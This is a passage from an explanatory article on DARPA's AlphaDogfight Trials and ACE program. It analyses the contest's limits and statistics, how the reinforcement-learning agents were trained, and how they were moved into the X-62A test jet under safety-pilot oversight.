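The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, without sensor noise. Agents received this data even when the opponent was directly behind them, where a pilot would have to twist around to look and the nose radar could not detect it. NASA's AML, by contrast, had to estimate its opponent's orientation. DeMay and colleagues list perfect state information among the contest's unrealistic features.

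APL tried to give Banger the same information as the agent. His headset displayed the distance to the agent, the closing speed, the difference in altitude, both jets' health and an enlarged picture of the other aircraft. An icon pointed toward the agent when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when Banger was under fire. A real F-16 doesn't display all of this. But Banger had to read the display and turn it into hand movements, whereas the agent's network received the same quantities as numbers and calculated its next command from them.

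Heron's agent updated its controls about ten times a second, not on the "nanosecond level" to which Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed part of its advantage. Bell thought this was slower than many of its competitors. He credited the agent's smooth flying, which kept the nose steady enough to hold the cone on the target. Its advantage over Banger may have come more from precision than from reaction time.

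The rules also allowed attacks that Banger had avoided throughout his career. The Air Force's training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and ban gun shots at angles above 135 degrees, meaning nearly head-on. The simulator enforced neither limit. Javorsek said that both aircraft "were violating routinely", so Banger did try to fight the way the agent did. But he told Aviation Week that he might still be uncomfortable flying into a position where he could hit something, "and the AI would exploit that".

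Heron's agent sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponents. The scoring rules that Pope and colleagues describe don't penalize collisions, so an agent had no incentive to avoid them unless its developers added one in training. In a real fight, a collision could kill both crews, and an attacker who destroys a jet at very short range may fly into the debris. Still, Banger said that in combat against a single enemy he would "love to have" an uncrewed aircraft take that shot, and an air force might accept the risk if nobody is aboard. The trials couldn't measure how often a real gun would hit in a head-on pass that lasts under two seconds, because the simulator assigned damage based on where the nose pointed.

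GTRI (2020), whose team finished sixth, pointed out that fighter pilots don't normally train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in a familiar setting. But because Banger flew from a chair with a headset, he pulled nine g without the physical strain that would have worn him down in a real jet. He had also watched the agent's earlier fights and could change his tactics between rounds, while the contest's rules forbade the agents to learn during the event.

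### What officials made of the result

Javorsek told reporters that day that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust anything from simulation and modeling alone. In DARPA's announcement he wrote of an agent "consistently beating a human pilot in this limited environment". He said that even if DARPA had a perfect system ready that day, it would take about ten years to put it into a combat jet such as an F-15 or F-16. He considered the match a success if it had convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making intelligent decisions.

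Other statements made stronger claims. Before the agent had fought a human, David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, opened the final by saying that the new tools were "now ready for weapons systems designers". Seven months later, Javorsek (2021) claimed in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, a set of conference slides, that the competition "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat". That claim is defensible because it is limited to "aspects" of air combat. Javorsek also wrote on the same slide that it is "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. The trials did not test this claim, because no pilot in them flew with AI assistance.

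### What five wins can support

Suppose the agent has the same chance $p$ of winning every fight, and that the fights are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. It then wins all five with probability $p^5$. To find the lowest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sweep, statisticians often set this probability to 5 percent:

$$p^5 = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55.$$

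The one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the agent's win rate is about 55 percent, because an agent that wins only 55 percent of its fights would still sweep a five-fight match about one time in 20. The 5–0 score is therefore good evidence that the agent would win more than half its fights against Banger under these rules, but weak evidence that it was nearly unbeatable. Heron's 16–4 win over Lockheed Martin gives a slightly higher bound, about 60 percent, despite the four losses, because it is based on 20 fights instead of five.

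Banger flew all five fights within minutes of each other, against an agent that didn't change, and lost most of them in much the same way, so the fights were hardly independent. If his training habits decided every fight, the match was closer to one result seen five times, and a single win gives a lower bound on $p$ of only 5 percent. His chances may also have improved from fight to fight as he learned, in which case there is no single $p$ to estimate.

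Adding Lockheed Martin's reported 5–0 would make ten wins in ten fights and raise the bound to about 74 percent, but that total combines two agents and possibly counts the same pilot twice. Even if the fights were independent, an agent would need 29 wins in a row to support the claim that it wins at least 90 percent of the time. The organizers would also have needed many more pilots, preferably with practice in the headset, to draw conclusions about F-16 pilots in general.

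## How the software agents learned to fight

A new agent's neural network starts with random weights, so it moves the controls at random, and the simulated F-16 soon drops through the altitude floor. After some weeks of training, a network of the same kind can beat an experienced pilot in the simulator. The developers decide what information it receives, which controls it moves and what earns a reward, but they leave it to work out most of its tactics by fighting. Pope and colleagues described these choices in detail for Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

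### Inputs, commands and the objective

The simulator sent Lockheed Martin's agent a list of numbers 50 times per simulated second. The list included the altitude, speed, roll, pitch and heading of both jets, the distance and direction to the opponent, and the agent's own fuel and thrust. It also included the change in many of these values over the previous fifth of a second. The agent responded with four numbers, one each for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator then moved both jets forward by one step and returned a reward, a single number that could be negative.

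The rule that turns inputs into commands is called a policy, and here the policy is the network. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward. Slides by Boeing and its subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences, another contestant, write the objective as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

*The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) defines the best policy $\pi^*$ as the one that earns the highest total reward on average, when a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for only $\gamma^t$ as much as the same reward now. The average is over everything that varies from fight to fight, such as starting positions and the opponent's moves.

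Lockheed Martin's team set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99. Because the agent takes 50 steps every second, a reward one second away counts for $0.99^{50}$, or 61 percent, of its full value, and a reward five seconds away for 8 percent. The agent therefore has almost no incentive to give up a good position now for a better one ten seconds later.

### Reward shaping

The contest's score is hard to learn from because it rewards only damage, and an agent that moves its controls at random will almost never hold another jet inside a two-degree cone. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for things that tend to lead to a hit, such as pointing the nose closer to the opponent. This technique, called reward shaping, speeds up learning and lets developers build in what pilots know.

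DeMay and colleagues, who trained APL's own agents for the contest, warn that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behavior. Shaping also limits what an agent can discover, because the developers build part of the solution into the reward.

### Lockheed Martin's agent

The team called its agent PHANG-MAN. It consisted of three low-level policies, each able to fight alone, and a policy selector, a fourth network that chose which one flew the jet. The control-zone policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The aggressive shooter went for close shots, which did the most damage. The conservative shooter tried to keep any firing position it had, even a distant one that scored little.

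The three differed mainly in their rewards, which the team built from these terms:

| Term | Effect | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | From +1 for sitting directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, to −1 for sitting in front of its nose | Control zone |
| Closing speed | Reward for approaching from behind, shrinking as the distance shrinks | Control zone |
| Too close | Penalty for following at less than about 800 feet | Control zone |
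| Nose angle | Penalty for pointing away from the opponent | Both shooters, selector |
| Hitting | Reward while the opponent is in range and within one degree of the nose | All |
| Being hit | Penalty for the reverse | All |
| Floor | Penalty of up to 4 for flying below about 1,300 feet | All |

The two shooter policies had no reward for getting behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Their penalty for pointing the nose $\theta$ degrees off target was $(\theta/180)^{4/9}$. Because the exponent is below one, even small errors created a strong incentive to keep correcting their aim. At 1.8 degrees off target, the penalty is 0.13, compared with 0.01 if it were proportional to the angle.

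The team trained all four networks with soft actor-critic, a method that uses two kinds of network. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the agent issues a given command in a given state. Training repeats four steps:

1. Copies of the agent fight in parallel and store what happened at each step in a memory of five million steps.
2. The training program draws a batch of 256 steps from the memory, favoring those with the most to teach.
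3. It adjusts the critic so that its estimate for each step moves toward the reward that the agent received plus the discounted value of the state that followed.
4. It adjusts the actor toward commands that the critic rates more highly.

The method also rewards the actor for varying its commands. Leaving out the discount, the objective becomes

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big],$$

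where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy's choices are in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. The bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives instead of settling on the first maneuver that works.

Once the low-level policies were good enough, the team froze their weights and trained the selector on top of them. The selector made a choice ten times a second. If the team applied the discount once per choice, as is usual, a reward five seconds away counted for 61 percent of its full value in the selector's training, compared with 8 percent for the low-level policies. This would have let the selector learn to plan further ahead.

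A low-level policy took up to a month to reach its best performance, and a selector up to a week. One rented Amazon machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards ran 21 simulations at a time, and the flight calculations were the bottleneck. The networks were wide but shallow, with a single hidden layer of 12,288 units for each low-level policy.

### Breaking off at 800 feet

Pope and colleagues attribute their agent's habit of breaking off inside 800 feet to training in which the jets had ten times their normal health. The shooters began every training fight with one jet already in the other's sights, and some fights ended in a single step. The extra health made the fights last longer, which gave the shooters more shooting practice. The agent also could not see its opponent's health, so it had no way to learn that one more second of fire would win.

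The published reward formulas point to another cause, which the paper doesn't discuss. Below 1,950 feet, the team multiplied the reward for a hit by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d-1000)/50}},$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet. This factor is close to 1 at 1,500 feet, one half at 1,000 and only 0.018 at 800. The penalty for being hit had no such cutoff until about 400 feet. For the aggressive shooter, the terms for each step come to:

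| Distance | Hitting the opponent | Being hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet | +3.5 | −3.4 |
| 800 feet | +0.04 | −3.8 |

When two jets point at each other at 1,500 feet, an agent that stays in the exchange gains about as much reward as it loses. At 800 feet, the penalty for being hit is about a hundred times the reward for a hit, so the agent does better by turning away. The selector's reward had the same cutoff. This doesn't prove that the cutoff caused the break-offs, since the tenfold health may have contributed, but one would expect these rewards to teach an agent to turn away. That was the wrong maneuver in the contest, where the closest shots did the most damage.

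Pope and colleagues did foresee that an agent rewarded only for closing speed would race up behind its opponent and fly past it, ending up in front of the opponent's gun. They therefore reduced the closing reward at short distances and added the penalty for getting too close.

### The team's own tests

The team built 13 versions of the full agent and flew each one in 100 fights against each of three opponents, which were the first version and the two shooters flying alone. Each set of 100 fights used 50 starting positions, once from each side. The version that went to the final won 191 of its 300 fights, lost 57 and drew 52. The first version won 157 and lost 105.

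If the fights were independent, luck alone would move the margin of wins over losses by about 14 either way. The improvement from a margin of 52 to one of 134 is therefore real, but a later version with a margin of 126 may have been just as good as the one the team submitted. When the team reduced the selector's reward to hits given and taken, the margin was only 91. This suggests reward shaping helped, although that version's training also differed in other ways.

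The three opponents used to test the agent were all Lockheed Martin's own, and two of them were parts of that agent. The team chose them because they resembled earlier agents from other companies, but the trials were a better test. The paper's only score against a person is the 5–0 win over a weapons-course graduate. Expert pilots also influenced the agent by watching replays of its low-level policies, and the team kept changing the rewards until the flying looked right.

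### Self-play, leagues and curricula

A scripted opponent soon stops being useful because the agent learns its patterns. In self-play, the agent fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. APL trained AlphaMav0 this way, using software called the Coliseum that stored copies of past versions. The newest version fought the stored ones until it won often enough. The Coliseum then stored a frozen copy of it and started on the next version.

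An agent needs the old copies because, if it trains only against its latest opponent, it adapts to that opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones. Fictitious self-play avoids this by drawing opponents evenly from all past versions, but it wastes fights on opponents that are too weak or too strong for the agent to learn from. Prioritized fictitious self-play instead uses past results to weight the draw. Researchers don't agree on the weights. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes giving more weight to harder opponents. *AgilePE* (2026), which also trains drones to chase and evade, describes giving more weight to opponents the agent has tended to beat.

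Lockheed Martin's agent started against easy scripted opponents. Once it won more than half its fights, the team added others, including earlier versions of itself and imitations of rival companies' agents, for a total of 30 besides the agent itself. After 100 fights against each, it faced the opponents that gave it trouble more often, but each opponent's share of fights stayed between 0.2 and 11.7 percent.

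Developers need a way to tell whether a new version is better. The Coliseum used Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the common form, a player rated $R_A$ should score

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

on average against a player rated $R_B$, so a lead of 200 points predicts about 76 percent. After each game, the system raises a player's rating if the player did better than predicted and lowers it if the player did worse. One number per agent assumes that skill runs along a single line. If agent A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three can end up with equal ratings that predict none of the results. Pope and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem, since none of their low-level policies was best against every opponent and from every starting position.

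A league goes further than a store of an agent's past versions because its members train for different purposes. The best-known example is the league that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper about a simpler strategy game, lists the members of AlphaStar's league as main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents or the whole league, so that the main agents can train against whatever beats them.

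Developers can also vary the difficulty of the task, which is called a curriculum. Aurora's had five stages. The agent started directly behind its opponent, then in other offensive positions, neutral positions, defensive positions, and finally right in front of the opponent's nose. Even an agent that can barely fly scores hits quickly in the early stages. DeMay and colleagues write that a well-designed curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary, although Aurora used both.

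### Heron's agent

Heron's team described its winning agent in interviews, which give much less detail than Lockheed Martin's paper. Bell, the agent's lead developer, told Aviation Week that it trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents. The agents in the league had different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the plane, and Bell credited this variety with making the winning agent hard to surprise. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, called the league "pretty similar" to AlphaStar's.

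Darcey also said that Heron's agent had stopped improving by early 2020. The team traced the problem to its training architecture, switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO) and started over. PPO limits how far any one update can move the policy, which protects what the agent has already learned from a bad update.

Bell said that Heron used only reinforcement learning and did not combine it with expert systems, Tech Monitor reported. The agent was also model-free, meaning that it did not calculate where either jet would go next, as NASA's AML did at every decision. It still had to anticipate in some sense. It issued about ten commands a second, and Bell told Aviation Today (2020) that it had to line up so that the next three seconds of flight would keep the target in the cone. Someone at Heron still had to write the rewards.

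Aviation Week put the agent's experience at "billions of dogfights" and also at 30 years of flying. These can't both be true. The article also mentions "at least 4 billion training examples", and if each were a dogfight, fitting them into 30 years would leave a quarter of a second per fight. The examples were probably single decisions. At ten decisions a second, 4 billion would make up almost 13 years of flight.

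### What the training can't guarantee

Training teaches an agent to act well in states like those it has met, but doesn't ensure that it will in others. Lockheed Martin's team found that even tiny differences could change the result of a fight. When it ran identical networks on two types of graphics processor, their outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because the processors round numbers differently. At 50 commands a second, these differences built up until the agent lost some fights on one processor that it won on the other. To address this, the team truncated inputs to six decimal places and commands to two.

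Testing can show that failures are uncommon, but showing that they are very rare takes a great many fights. The final version of Lockheed Martin's agent never lost by hitting the floor in its 300 test fights. That record is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with losing one fight in 100 that way. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot of uncrewed aircraft, cites the service's test guidance, which counts a likelihood of one in 10,000 as medium and one in 10 million as negligible. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 fights in a row without a floor hit. A simulator can run that many, but the result would only hold for opponents and starting positions like those in the test.

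A pilot flying alongside such an agent would also want to know why it turned. The two-level design helps a little, because an engineer can see which policy the selector chose at any moment. Pope and colleagues found that the agent used the policies in different proportions against an opponent that moved at random than against a copy of itself. But the name "conservative shooter" describes the rewards that shaped the policy and doesn't explain a particular turn, and the policy is still a network with 12,288 hidden units. Aurora's team, which built a similar hierarchy partly to make its agent easier to explain, concluded that performance and interpretability are "hard to balance".

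### Training since 2020

Researchers still rely on much the same algorithms. *AgilePE* used a multi-agent form of PPO in 2026, nine years after PPO appeared. But the tasks have grown. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains teams of simulated F-16s and older A-4 attack jets. A commander network chooses which of three low-level policies flies each aircraft, much as Lockheed Martin's selector did, but all jets of one type share the same networks.

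In its four-stage curriculum, the opponents first chase random targets, then pursue the agent with slight disturbances in their flying, then are copies of the agent, and finally come from a mixed league. The commander trains against opponents that pick among the low-level policies at fixed odds of 40, 40 and 20 percent, so it gets no practice against an enemy that plans.

The Generals.io paper instead tries to simplify the training. It tests whether an agent can reach the top level by fighting only its current self, not past versions, with a reward only for the final result. According to its title, the agent can. This approach would be attractive for air combat because it removes the shaped rewards that can go wrong. But an agent playing a strategy game at random still wins or loses every game and so learns something from each one, while an agent flying at random mostly crashes and learns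 little about fighting.

Search built a training environment, Tunnel, to make experiments with fighters quick and cheap. It simulates realistic F-16 dynamics in fewer than 300 lines of Python code. The agent must fly about 1.5 nautical miles through a tunnel four wingspans wide without touching the walls, using simulated sensors that measure the distance to them. Developers can swap the sensors, the rewards or the mission within days. ACE's teams, by contrast, often spent months learning the program's software and had to work with fixed inputs and commands.

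He used PPO first and revised the reward as he went, drawing on the results of an earlier project called Trackmania. The agent began with a penalty for straying from the center and later earned growing rewards for passing targets. It sometimes reached the end but never reliably, and a network with memory did no better. Search then successfully trained a network to copy an autopilot that could already fly the tunnel. Copying a simpler hand-built controller failed, even though that controller flew the tunnel reliably.

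Search concluded that developers should pick the simplest method that works reliably. His evidence against reinforcement learning is weak, since the whole study took a week and Lockheed Martin's policies needed up to a month each. Copying has an advantage in a task like this one, where an autopilot can demonstrate the right answer, but nobody has an autopilot that can show how to win a dogfight. Search calls reinforcement learning reliable for air-to-air engagements, and he expects copying to become more useful once the Air Force can supply good recordings of fighter training flights.

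## Moving the agents from simulation into the X-62A

In training, the agents sent their commands to a simulated F-16. To fly a real one, they needed a jet that would accept commands from software, respond much as the simulated jet had, and let engineers replace the software between flights. The X-62A had been imitating other aircraft since the 1990s, so it already had some of the equipment. The Air Force Research Laboratory spent about $15 million on upgrading it, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023). Chris Cotting, director of research at the Test Pilot School, compared its old computers to iMacs from around 2000.

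### How the jet imitates other aircraft

The F-16 is unstable by design, which makes it more maneuverable. It doesn't settle back into steady flight after a disturbance, so a flight control computer constantly adjusts the control surfaces, the movable parts of the wings and tail. A pilot never moves these surfaces directly. The pilot pulls the stick back to request more g or pushes it sideways to request a roll rate, and the computer works out how to move the surfaces. Like pilots, ACE's agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. Search cites earlier work suggesting that an agent would probably fail if it had to move the surfaces itself.

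The X-62A has a second set of computers, the VISTA Simulation System, which Calspan supplies. It is a variable-stability system, meaning it changes how the jet responds to the stick and to its own motion. A test pilot can use it to make the X-62A handle like a C-17 transport.

Roll is the simplest example. If $p$ is the roll rate and $\delta$ the deflection of the surfaces, then roughly

$$\dot p = -a\,p + b\,\delta,$$

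where $a$ describes how strongly the air resists the roll and $b$ how well the surfaces work. The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, a set of slides about an older version of the system, shows it multiplying the pilot's commands by one set of numbers and the jet's measured motion by another. For a stick input $s$, this means $\delta = k_1 s + k_2 p$, and the jet then rolls according to

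$$\dot p = -(a - b k_2)\,p + b k_1 s.$$

Engineers can give the jet the roll response of a different aircraft by choosing $k_1$ and $k_2$. A fighter that builds up most of its roll rate in 0.4 seconds has an $a$ of 2.5. To imitate a transport that takes one second, they set $b k_2$ to 1.5, so that $a - b k_2$ is 1.

The recent upgrade added Lockheed Martin's Model Following Algorithm. In model following, a computer on the jet simulates the aircraft to imitate and feeds the commands to that simulation. The algorithm then moves the real surfaces so that the jet follows the simulated one. A common form is

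$$\delta = \delta_m + K(x_m - x),$$

where $\delta_m$ is the deflection that should produce the simulated motion, $x_m$ is the state of the simulated aircraft, $x$ is the measured state of the real one, and $K$ sets how strongly the algorithm corrects the difference. Cotting explained the idea to Edwards Air Force Base when the school tested an earlier controller on the same jet. He called the simulated aircraft a reference model, "a set of dynamics we would like the airplane to fly".

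For ACE, the X-62A imitated an F-16. Cotting told Breaking Defense that individual F-16s perform slightly differently, and that flying a simulated version eliminates the variation. In the DARPA video that The War Zone covered, Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the jet, said that agents send their commands as if to a simulated model of the aircraft. Imitating an F-16 should help a learned agent, because the jet then behaves more like the one the agent trained on.

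The imitation can't exceed what the real jet is able or allowed to do. According to the slides, the X-62A is limited to 6.8 g with the older simulation system switched on, while an ordinary F-16 can pull 9 g. If the upgraded system has a similar limit, an agent that learned to fight at 9 g would turn less tightly in the air than it did in simulation.

### From the agent's output to the control surfaces

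Agents run inside another part of the upgrade, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS). Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023), Calspan (2022) and the Breaking Defense article describe its suppliers and functions.

| Part | Supplier | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SACS | Lockheed Martin | Hosts the agents, sends them the jet's state and passes on their commands |
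| Mission computer, nicknamed the Einstein Box | Lockheed Martin | Provides the computing for SACS |
| Model Following Algorithm | Lockheed Martin | Makes the jet move like a simulated aircraft |
| VISTA Simulation System | Calspan | Runs the imitation and disengages if it detects unsafe commands |
| Original flight control computer | Part of the F-16 | Flies the jet whenever the simulation system is off |

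Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how a command travels through the jet. Their software, which they flew in September 2024, adjusted a human pilot's commands to keep the jet within limits, so it was not an ACE agent, but it used the same equipment:

1. SACS sends the software the state of the aircraft.
2. The software returns a load factor, meaning the number of g to pull, and a roll rate.
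3. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose should rise. The roll rate needs no conversion.
4. Lower layers of the control system work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

The flight model in the paper shows what the conversion involves. With the wings level, a load factor $N_z$ at speed $V$ and pitch angle $\theta$ raises the nose at

$$\dot\theta = \frac{g}{V}\,(N_z - \cos\theta).$$

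A request for 5 g in level flight at 250 meters per second therefore becomes a pitch rate of about 9 degrees per second. An ACE agent's stick commands probably went through a similar conversion, since an F-16's stick also commands g and roll rate. Singletary and colleagues' software didn't control the jet's speed, so their account doesn't cover the agents' throttle commands.

ACE's agents didn't have to find their opponents. Search writes that they received the adversary's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could send megabits of data per second that would need processing first. When the opponent was simulated, the computer that created it already had its position. For the later flights against crewed jets, Chase Kohler, a spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that human operators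 locked onto the targets while the agent flew. The X-62A was still waiting for its radar in early 2026, according to The Aviationist, so he may have meant that the operators chose which aircraft's position to send to the agent.

In flight, the pilot takes the jet to the right speed and altitude. The person in the front seat loads the simulated F-16, the pilot engages it, and the person in front uses a tablet to load an agent into SACS. Pushing a button then gives the agent control. The safety pilot in the back seat can shut off the whole system at any time, which returns the jet to its normal F-16 controls.

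### Tests before flight

ACE had skipped its planned small-aircraft stage, although APL flew some algorithms on small aircraft of its own. Such flights can reveal faults in the software and its connections to the aircraft, but little about how an agent will handle a fighter. Search considers even simulations of small drones a poor guide to fast jets, because their speeds and maneuverability differ too much.

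The teams then tested the agents in several kinds of simulation. In a software-in-the-loop test, the agent's code runs on ordinary computers against a simulated aircraft. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, it runs on the equipment that will fly, while a simulator supplies the data. Hardware tests can reveal problems such as calculations that take too long or numbers in the wrong units. They can also show whether different hardware changes an agent's behavior, as happened to Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team when a different graphics processor changed the results of some fights. The X-62A can act as its own simulator on the ground, so engineers could run hardware tests in the jet.

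Preparation was usually slow. According to Search, ACE's training timelines could run to years, and teams had to give up experiments with new methods to meet them. A team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, formed in 2022, finished its preparation in six months. It used a liquid time-constant network, a neural network whose units respond faster or slower depending on their inputs.

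In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, which had bought the developer of the winning AlphaDogfight agent, published some of its criteria for letting an agent fly. The company expected an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90 percent of the fights it started on the offensive and to die in fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive. It also measured how smoothly the agent moved the controls, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed the gun.

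These numbers mean little without knowing the opponent, which Shield AI doesn't name. If an agent fought a copy of itself, every kill by the copy that started behind would be a death for the other, so a 90 percent kill rate on offense would mean a 90 percent death rate on defense. An agent can meet both criteria only against opponents clearly weaker than itself. The company's account also has no criterion for neutral starts, where the AlphaDogfight finalists had done most of their damage.

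The kill rates describe only fights in the simulator, where they were easy to measure precisely. Shield AI ran millions of dogfights a day, and in just 1,000 fights, chance would typically shift a 90 percent kill rate by only about one percentage point.

### The December 2022 flights

The first flights with learned agents served two programs. ACE's agents flew dogfights. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) program practiced basic flying and navigation and fought one-against-one beyond visual range. All the opponents and weapons were simulated, and AI agents controlled ACE's opponents.

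The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between December 1 and 16. Breaking Defense reports that the flights were supposed to start on December 1 but began on December 9, with two agents flying less than two hours apart. Twelve flights would still have been possible, since December 9 to 16 had six working days and Cotting said the jet could fly twice a day. Terry Wilson, who managed AACO, counted about eight flights for ACE and six for his own program. His total of about 14 may be higher than the laboratory's because some flights served both programs or because his numbers were approximate.

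Lockheed Martin claimed that an AI agent flew the jet for more than 17 hours. That averages about 85 minutes for each of the 12 flights, which sounds like the length of a whole flight. A pilot first took the jet to the right speed and altitude, so the agents were probably in control for considerably less time.

James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in a video that DefenseScoop (2024) quoted that the flights were the first in which machine-learning agents controlled the flight path of a fighter. Ryan Hefron, ACE's program manager, said that his teams met no major issues "but did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". He said the differences were to be expected but did not specify them. Neither DARPA nor the laboratory reported how many of the simulated fights the agents won.

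The simulated opponents made those differences easier to interpret. If an agent fights the same simulated opponent in the laboratory and in the air, a change in its performance has to come from the jet, its onboard systems or the weather. With a human opponent, the pilot's choices could also explain it. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) used this method on a small drone. The drone's first attempts to intercept a target failed, and it was unclear whether the learned controller or the system that located the target was at fault. The drone was then able to intercept a virtual target, which showed that the controller worked.

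### The simulation-to-flight gap

The simulation-to-flight gap is the difference between how an agent behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real aircraft. One cause is error in the model of the jet. Singletary and colleagues, for example, modeled the jet's load factor $N_z$ as following the commanded value $u_z$ with a simple lag:

$$\dot N_z = \frac{1}{\tau}\,(u_z - N_z).$$

In this model, the g-force approaches the commanded value but never exceeds it, so capping the command at 4 g keeps the jet within 4 g. In flight, the measured g-force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. That did no harm, but a learned agent bases each command on the result of the last one, so small errors can build up.

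Suppose an agent trained with a lag $\tau$ of 0.2 seconds flies a jet whose lag is 0.4 seconds (both numbers are made up). If it commands 5 g from level flight, the jet reaches only about 2.6 g after 0.2 seconds, compared with about 3.5 g in training. The agent may respond by commanding more g, and then swing the jet's nose past the target when the g builds up.

Timing can also differ between simulation and flight. The drone's controller trained with 40 to 50 updates per second but received only 10 to 20 in early flight tests. In simulation, each engagement ended when the drone reached the target, so its training never covered what happens afterward. In the air, the drone flew on through the virtual target and then maneuvered aggressively to find it again.

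Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told the Associated Press that until you fly, "It's all guesswork" (KSL, *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*, 2024). Model following narrows the gap between simulation and flight by making the jet behave more like the simulator. Developers can also correct the simulator, train the agent to tolerate errors, or change what the agent tries to do.

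To correct the simulator, engineers compare its predictions with recordings of real flights. If $\theta$ stands for the simulator's adjustable numbers, such as drag or the lag above, they typically look for the values that make the differences smallest:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \big\lVert x_t^{\text{flight}} - x_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\big\rVert^2.$$

The X-62A's flight data was used to improve both the agents and the models of the aircraft, an official told the Air Force Research Laboratory. But the data only improves the models for conditions the jet has flown in, and a dogfight moves through many combinations of speed, altitude and g.

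In randomized simulation, developers change $\theta$ from one training fight to the next, so the agent has to find a policy that works well on average across many versions of the jet. If the range of $\theta$ is too narrow, the real jet may fall outside it. If it is too wide, the agent may learn cautious maneuvers that suit every simulated jet but make poor use of the real one.

Pilots' feedback can reveal problems that the recordings don't. In early flights, Shield AI's agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied the agent's closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Shield AI doesn't give the rule itself, but a simple version would be to close by no more than one foot per second for every 20 feet of distance. The distance $d$ then shrinks according to

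$$d(t) = d_0\, e^{-t/20},$$

with $t$ in seconds. From 3,000 feet, the jet may close at 150 feet per second, but at 1,000 feet only at 50. An attacker that kept closing at 150 would have less than seven seconds between the 1,000-foot mark and its opponent. It would have to shoot quickly and break away, or fly past and end up in front of the opponent's gun.

Shield AI's engineers added the rule to the agent's training and reported immediate improvements in precision and safety, but published no figures. The company presents the problem as an example of simulation not matching reality, but a perfect model of the jet might not have prevented it. An agent will close too fast in any simulator if its reward doesn't discourage doing so. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team had reduced its agent's reward for closing speed at short range for a similar reason.

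### Changing the software between flights

ACE's teams flew the X-62A 21 times in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023 and reprogrammed the agents almost daily. In total, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. They could make changes this often because the safety systems worked independently of the agents. An AACO official told the laboratory that his team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without raising airworthiness or safety issues.

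The 100,000 lines come to almost 4,800 per flight, but the figure is a poor measure of how much the agents' behavior changed. Retraining can make a network fly very differently by changing only its weights, which are data, not code. Engineers can also rewrite thousands of lines that have no effect on the flying. The total may also count a line five times if a team rewrote it five times.

Frequent changes to the agents make testing harder, because each new version is to some extent a new pilot. A good flight by one version is weaker evidence about the next. The 21 flights were divided among several developers and many versions, so no single version could have flown much, and the flights tested the process of training, flying and correcting agents more thoroughly than they tested any one agent.

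### Have Remy and the loop back to simulation

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, to train agents to dodge missiles. The main purpose of the project, called Have Remy, was to test a method for moving agents from simulation into a real jet. It was also the first time one of Lockheed Martin's own agents directly controlled the X-62A.

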